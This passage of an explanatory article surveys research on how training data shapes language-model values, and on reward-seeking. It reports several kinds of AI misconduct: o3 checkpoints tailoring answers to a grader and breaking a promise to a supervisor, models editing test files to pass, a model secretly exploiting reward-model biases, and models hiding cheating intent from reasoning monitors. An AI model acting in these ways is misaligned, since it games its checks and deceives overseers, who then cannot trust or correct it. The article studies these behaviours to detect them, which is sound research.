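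The researchers repeated the test after each stage of training. Values changed most during instruction SFT and DPO, less during the earlier SFT on reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which used only verifiable rewards. SFT raised values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness". DPO then lowered these safety-related values and raised others, such as "luxury" and "goal orientation". This agrees with Goodfire's finding that DPO on the same family of data weakened safeguards.

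*Value Drifts* (2025) classified the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on topics such as immigration over the course of training, and found that SFT generally establishes a model's values. The large changes during Olmo's DPO stage don't necessarily contradict this, because the studies used different data and measured different things. For example, a model could become much less likely to refuse while keeping the same view of immigration.

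It is also uncertain how well these rankings describe behaviour. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, which used the same queries, found that rankings sometimes predicted what models did in new situations unrelated to safety, but not consistently.

### The refusal confounder

For some values in the test, the responses that score 6 are nearly all refusals. For example, a response can strongly favour "intellectual property rights" by declining to help copy something. If a model becomes less willing to refuse but doesn't otherwise change, its scores will fall on all of these values, and the ranking will make this one change look like changes in dozens of values.

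A value's refusal score is the share of its top-rated example responses that are refusals. Across values, these scores correlated strongly and positively with the value rankings of Claude models, and strongly and negatively with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of the apparent difference in values between these models may therefore be a difference in how readily they refuse.

The researchers then built a second test from queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would answer, with no refusals among the example responses. Changes in values still correlated with the old refusal scores, though less strongly, so removing refusals from the test doesn't make the 265 values independent. A broader tendency towards safety may link these values, so that a model that refuses more also gives more cautious answers when it does help.

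### Predicting changes in values from the data

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* also tests whether the training data can predict these changes. Data attribution alone can't predict them, because any behaviour will have a most influential training example. After DPO, for example, Olmo sometimes validated a user's psychotic beliefs. The preference pair ranked most responsible for this favoured compliance and the lowest-ranked pair favoured refusal, but the ranking doesn't explain why the pairs favouring compliance prevailed.

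The study compares three ways to represent what a training example teaches:

- The gradient method calculates which change in the model's internal state would lower the training loss.
- The activation method subtracts the internal state for the rejected response from the state for the chosen one. For SFT, it compares the response in the data with the one the model would naturally give.
- The embedding method takes the same differences using an outside text embedding model, so it ignores how the model being trained represents the text.

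Each method also builds a direction for every value from the example responses in the test. If uᵢ is the vector for training example i and v is the direction for a value, then

predicted change = average of uᵢ·v over the dataset.

The researchers use only the order of these predictions. A direction might have a positive average for almost any dataset, so a positive number alone doesn't mean the value will rise. They compare the predicted and actual orders using Spearman correlation, another measure of how well two rankings agree.

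Most correlations were positive. Activations worked best for DPO and embeddings for SFT, and using 1 per cent of a dataset gave similar predictions to using all of it. Some of Olmo's safety-related values fell after it was trained on faulty code. The activations predicted this moderately well, but the embeddings, which reflected only harmless programming questions, did not.

The study describes its results on prediction as "somewhat inconclusive". Changes in willingness to refuse could explain much of the predictive success, and two underlying dimensions accounted for much of the variation between the value directions. Sun, Conmy and Engels reported a Spearman correlation of 0.741 for DPO in an earlier version of the work, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They also found that most of the change in values came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, and they suspected their method was detecting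 only this.

The methods also failed on some datasets. In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the activation method predicted that DPO would make Olmo safer, but Olmo became less safe. For example, if Olmo's own answer would score 9 out of 10 for safety, the chosen response 4 and the rejected response 2, moving towards the chosen response makes Olmo less safe. A method that looks only at the difference between the two responses can't detect this.

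The model's existing habits also affect how much it learns. In a smaller DPO run, swapping the chosen and rejected responses produced larger and more predictable changes than the original labels did, although the differences between responses were the same size. The swapped labels favoured refusals, which SFT had already taught Olmo to give. The study's methods can predict the order of the changes but not their size.

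### Why the two results can't be compared directly

Goodfire's R² of 0.9 can't be fairly compared with a Spearman correlation of 0.741, because R² depends on the sizes of the changes and Spearman correlation depends only on their order. Squaring the Spearman correlation, which gives 0.55, doesn't fix this.

The two studies also predicted different things. Bhalla and colleagues predicted shifts in network features on prompts from the training dataset, and many of the prominent features concern formatting or stock phrases. The Olmo study predicted how a separate judge would score values on queries from outside the training data. Its method had to infer a choice between two values from a difference in the data, while Bhalla and colleagues expressed both predictions and outcomes in terms of features. They used Llama 3.1 8B, and the Olmo study used Olmo 3 7B.

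A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same model and data and score them on the same outcomes. It would also include a baseline that predicts only whether the model will refuse more or less, since both studies found a general change in refusals.

### Style and formatting

Two studies used sparse features to imitate preference training and found that much of what the training changes is style. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) froze two Gemma 2 models and trained a small added network to raise or lower sparse features at one layer. They trained it on preference pairs from UltraFeedback using SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't need a reference model. All the learned changes had to pass through the features, so the researchers could see which ones training used.

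A language model identified style features, such as those for punctuation and lists, and alignment features, such as those for honesty and safety. The researchers then switched off the adjustments to each type of feature and measured how much of the improvement in training loss disappeared. The table gives approximate figures calculated from their results.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
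| Style features as a share of active features | 19% before, 50% after | 12% before, 42% after |
| Alignment features as a share of active features | 23% before, 13% after | 19% before, 9% after |
| Improvement lost without style adjustments | 58% | 21% |
| Improvement lost without alignment adjustments | 1% | 6% |

Style features clearly mattered more than alignment features in both models, but in the larger one, switching off either type alone preserved most of the improvement. The trained models also wrote very poor answers. The 9-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent, and its score on school mathematics fell from 75.7 per cent to zero. Ordinary preference training doesn't usually do this much damage, so the added network may have relied on style more heavily than a normal policy would. When Ferrao and colleagues retrained the network without access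 to style features, truthfulness scores rose and the answers improved slightly, but were still far worse than the original model's.

In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) changed a model's features as it generated text, without changing its weights. From UltraFeedback pairs, they calculated which response features are more common in chosen answers when a given feature appears in the prompt. For a new prompt, their method looks up the features associated with rejected answers and weakens any that become active.

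With Gemma 2 9B, this raised the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 4.39 to 5.02, about the same as the 5.05 that DPO achieved. DPO did considerably better with Qwen3 8B. Wedgwood and colleagues report that signals of style and discourse dominated the features they changed, so part of the gain may reflect how the judge model grades style. Length doesn't seem to explain the gain, since the Gemma models' AlpacaEval answers became slightly shorter. The larger Gemma model's scores also rose on coding and mathematics.

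Both studies used UltraFeedback, so they are not independent evidence about preference data in general. They also measured how much of the training signal concerns style, not how much style matters to users. DPO on Dolci changed both formatting and refusals, and a small change in refusals can do more harm than a large increase in bold text.

### Measuring values in real conversations

Test prompts may not reflect how people use a deployed model. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, instead examines 309,815 conversations on Claude.ai in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample covers Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 20 languages, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each model in each language.

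The researchers used a privacy-preserving tool in which Claude marked each of 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of the conversation. They adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, because a request for comfort usually gets a warmer answer than a request for a code review. They then looked for values that tend to appear together and reduced them to four axes: deference versus caution, warmth versus rigour, depth versus brevity, and candour versus execution.

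On average, Sonnet 4.6 leaned 0.14 standard deviations towards deference and Opus 4.7 leaned 0.24 towards caution. The 0.38 gap between them is about as large as the gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models on agency words. It is detectable across many conversations, but a user could easily miss it in one. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian, so two people who ask about the same business plan in different languages might get different impressions of the plan's quality.

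The four axes capture only 15 per cent of the variation in expressed values. Claude also labelled its own answers, so if it labels warmth more readily in Hindi than in Russian, the results could show a difference even where the answers are equally warm. However, the model profiles match the impressions of users and Anthropic staff, which is some evidence that the axes measure something real.

### The missing links to training

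Anthropic doesn't yet know which properties of its training data cause these differences. A model uses the same weights in Hindi and Russian, so a real difference between its answers must come from what those weights learned about each language or from remaining differences between the conversations. Differences between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could come from any stage of training, and could reflect biases already present in their base models.

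Outsiders can't trace these differences as Goodfire did for Olmo, because Anthropic hasn't published Claude's preference data, reward models or intermediate checkpoints. The Olmo studies had most of the training history but used test prompts instead of records of real use. No study described here follows a single preference from the data through a reward model and into a deployed model's conversations.

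Anthropic suggests adjusting character training or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and checking whether Claude's position on the axes moves as expected. In the clearest version of this test, researchers would train two copies of a model that differ only in one set of preference data, then give both the same requests. They would need to count refusals separately, because a model that merely refuses less often might appear to have moved from caution towards deference.

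## When a model learns to please the grader

Even if developers knew exactly how much weight a reward model gives each property of a response, they might still not know what a policy trained against it had learned. As with the accuracy grader mentioned earlier, the policy might have adopted the rewarded value, or it might only have learned to produce whatever its grader rewards.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as how far a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, an automatic check in a test or a monitor after release. A model may earn a high reward without representing a grader, so a high reward alone doesn't make it a reward-seeker. Reward hacking doesn't either. A coding model that always marks difficult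 tests as "skip" is hacking its reward, but this may be a narrow habit with no wider aim.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose a developer trains two models on 100 coding tasks. The unit tests are correct for 98 tasks and wrong for the other two. One model learns to write working code, and the other learns to write code that passes the tests.

| Situation | Model that aims for working code | Model that aims for a good grade |
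|---|---|---|
| 98 tasks with correct tests | Passes all 98 | Passes all 98 |
| Two tasks with faulty tests | Writes correct code and fails | Writes wrong code and passes |
| A user's task with no tests | Writes working code | Writes whatever it thinks a grader would accept |

Training rewards the two models equally on the first 98 tasks and rewards the wrong one more on the other two. The difference between the models matters most in the last row, where nobody is checking.

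More varied training tasks may not fix a model that has learned to follow the grader. Every new task in reinforcement learning comes with a grader, so the model can score well on the new tasks too. More varied examples often do fix models that have learned the wrong thing in other ways. OpenAI gives the example of a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray. Adding X-rays from more hospitals would make that shortcut less useful.

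A reward-seeker may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want it only to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further training that would change that goal. The definition covers both because they look the same while a grader is present. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as an open question whether reward-seekers are harder to align, and says the case that they are is strongest when they want approval only as a means to something else.

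Some models openly reason about graders. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, but metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. A checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3 reasoned about the grader and answered 4. Across the tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to provoke such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

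A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal its awareness of a grader. For Claude Opus 4.8, Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Readers of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, an online summary of the study, quoted Anthropic's tests on a later model, in which natural language autoencoders detected awareness that sparse autoencoders missed. Such awareness isn't always harmful. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signal for it, the main changes were in style and presentation, and the model didn't become noticeably more misaligned.

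### An audit for a hidden objective

The model with 52 reward-model biases, mentioned earlier as a test of natural language autoencoders, comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model learned to secretly exploit 47 of these biases during training. The finished model also exploited others that it knew about only from documents and that training had never rewarded.

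This result distinguishes a model that learned 47 separate habits from one that learned to please reward models. Only the second would have a reason to act on a 48th bias it had merely read about. An auditor who reconstructed the training reward might find the chocolate preference and every other rewarded habit, yet miss the aim that connected them.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and they discovered the objective using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not discover the objective.

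Anthropic later built a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, using the same three stages of training, and reports that prompting alone also fails to expose its objective. Access to a model's internals and training data therefore seems to help a great deal. But the training data contained documents that spelled out the biases, so the successful teams had something definite to find. A model that became a reward-seeker through ordinary reinforcement learning would have no such documents in its training data.

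### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI use similar documents to measure reward-seeking instead of creating it. They change what a model believes its grader rewards, then check whether its behaviour changes to match.

To do this, the researchers use synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on made-up articles, memos and textbooks that treat a claim as established fact. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test, then do whatever it thinks the real evaluator wants. The documents describe only what somebody prefers. They never show an AI system acting on that preference, because the model could then copy the behaviour.

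Teaching a model one belief about what graders like isn't enough to show whether it is trying to please them. A model that learns that graders like double quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and adopt them to help users. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

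To avoid this, the documents always set two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens of documents, half for each authority. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

gap = logit R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users prefer double),

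where logit R = log(R / (1 − R)). Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks 80 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. The gap is log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader, and a gap of zero means that swapping the preferences made no difference. The logit keeps the measure usable when a model almost always or almost never uses a style, since a plain difference in percentages would then have little room to grow.

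The researchers measured three choices of coding style: which quotation marks the code uses, whether it uses loops or more compact list comprehensions, and whether it handles errors or stops at once. They compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws.

They first tried the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, it worked for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, partly because gpt-oss-120b had favoured the grader from the start. The method therefore seems better at detecting how training shifts a model than at identifying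 which authority the model serves.

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run for o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

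Averaged over all tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the other authorities (users, the leadership and European law) grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, all six gaps should have grown. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on short programming tasks and on one set of agentic tasks, but uncertain on two other sets that the researchers examined closely.

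Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its task only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Belief taught by the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
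| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap on the logit scale | about 0.7 | about 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it read any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to deceive. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its promise even though its developers supposedly wanted the task finished. A developer who saw only this good behaviour could easily have mistaken it for a commitment to honesty.

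The late checkpoint's choice depended on the grader, at least in this setting. A model that wanted only to finish the task would have broken its promise under both sets of documents. This bears on the sceptical view of reward hacking in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, which argues that o3 probably wouldn't seize control of its own reward if it could, and that it only wants to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts. The result doesn't show that the late checkpoint cares about reward everywhere, or that it would try to take control of the reward process.

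A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying figures in a report, showed a similar pattern. However, both honesty tests set the grader only against the leadership, so the evidence that the change is specific to the grader comes from the coding style tests.

The researchers also examined two models that had learned to cheat by editing test files when Redwood Research trained them with rewards for passing unit tests. On short tasks, the average gap in the use of list comprehensions rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheats. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took up reward-seeking faster. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models had apparently learned something broader than that.

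The o3 result comes from one training run, and the method has weaknesses. Models sometimes recalled the implanted beliefs when asked about them but failed to use them in a task. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise the documents and the training method many times before getting reliable results. So if a new model shows no effect, it may not be a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have worked on it.

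### The attempt on Olmo 3

This ambiguity affects the first published attempt to repeat the work on an open model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to checkpoints of Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the effect did not replicate. The attempt began as a training-course project, and vigji has published the code, the documents and all the test outputs, so others can check whether the beliefs took hold.

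Several differences could explain the contrast with o3. Ai2's Olmo 3 models have 7 or 32 billion parameters. o3 was a leading commercial model and is probably larger, though OpenAI has not published its size. A smaller model may be less able to represent its grader or to connect the documents with a task. Olmo had also gone through supervised training and DPO, which changed its values more than its final reinforcement learning did, while the o3 checkpoints came from a run focused on capabilities.

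The finetuning also differed. OpenAI updated all the weights of the o3 checkpoints, while vigji trained adapters, small sets of added weights. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Højmark and colleagues found large effects using adapters on gpt-oss-120b.

The variety of the training tasks may matter more. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training should favour reasoning about reward over simpler habits that also score well. Checking for off-by-one errors helps with some tasks, while working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. In the toy model, training therefore favours reward-seeking if the tasks are diverse enough, even if it is rare at first. This hypothesis would fit both results if o3's training was more diverse than Olmo's, but the toy model does not measure either run.

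Olmo's reinforcement learning does seem to affect a related tendency. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions that differ only in about three extra weeks of RLVR. The version with more training mentioned roughly twice as often that it might be under evaluation. This doesn't contradict vigji's result, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour to please the grader, but vigji's test may be worth repeating on the version with more training.

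The two studies show that a long run of reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but not that every run does. A stronger comparison would train one model on narrow and diverse sets of tasks, save checkpoints during training, and confirm at each one that the model had learned the documents equally well.

### Measuring which pressures favour a trait

Contrastive belief updates can show that a trait has become more common, but not which part of the training caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition to identify the cause. This formal framework, developed with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to give researchers a shared way to compare and test qualitative arguments about what training encourages, and to let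 developers correct the cause of a misaligned trait. The researchers report verifying it on several training pipelines and models.

A simplified calculation shows how such pressures can be separated. It follows from the formula for the optimal policy in the first section and is not Apollo's own decomposition. Let p be the share of responses that have a trait. If β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, then

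change in p ≈ (1/β) · p(1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it).

Suppose 10 per cent of a model's responses involve reasoning about the grader, and these score 2 points higher on average than the others. With β = 10, the change is 0.1 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.018, so the share rises from 10 to about 11.8 per cent. If the share were already 50 per cent, the same advantage would raise it to about 55 per cent. A rare trait therefore spreads slowly at first, even when its reward advantage is large.

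The reward may be a sum of several parts. If unit tests account for 0.4 of the 2 points and a judge of coding style accounts for 1.6, the tests contribute 0.36 percentage points to the rise and the judge contributes 1.44. A developer who wanted less reasoning about graders would do better to fix the judge than the tests.

In the formula, a trait only has to be associated with reward to spread. Reasoning about the grader would spread even if it were useless, as long as it tended to appear in responses that scored well for another reason. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a trait rewarded in coding can spread to conversations where nobody rewarded it.

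### Penalising what a model writes

A penalty meant to stop an unwanted behaviour may change something else instead. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes reasoning models that wrote openly about their plans to cheat while training on coding tasks. When the researchers penalised a model for such statements, it learned to hide its intent and kept cheating.

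Suppose, for example, that a passing answer earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 60 per cent of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.5 points.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes an honest attempt earn more reward than a shortcut mentioned in the written reasoning, as the developer intended. But an unmentioned shortcut earns more than either, so training favours it as soon as the model begins to try it. Anyone who monitored only the written reasoning would see shortcuts becoming rarer and might conclude that the penalty had worked.

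Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong optimisation pressure on a model's written reasoning. Leaving the reasoning alone avoids rewarding the model for omissions, though the reasoning may still be incomplete, since a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. Developers can still penalise the shortcut, but they need a check that detects it in the model's actions, whether or not the model mentions it.
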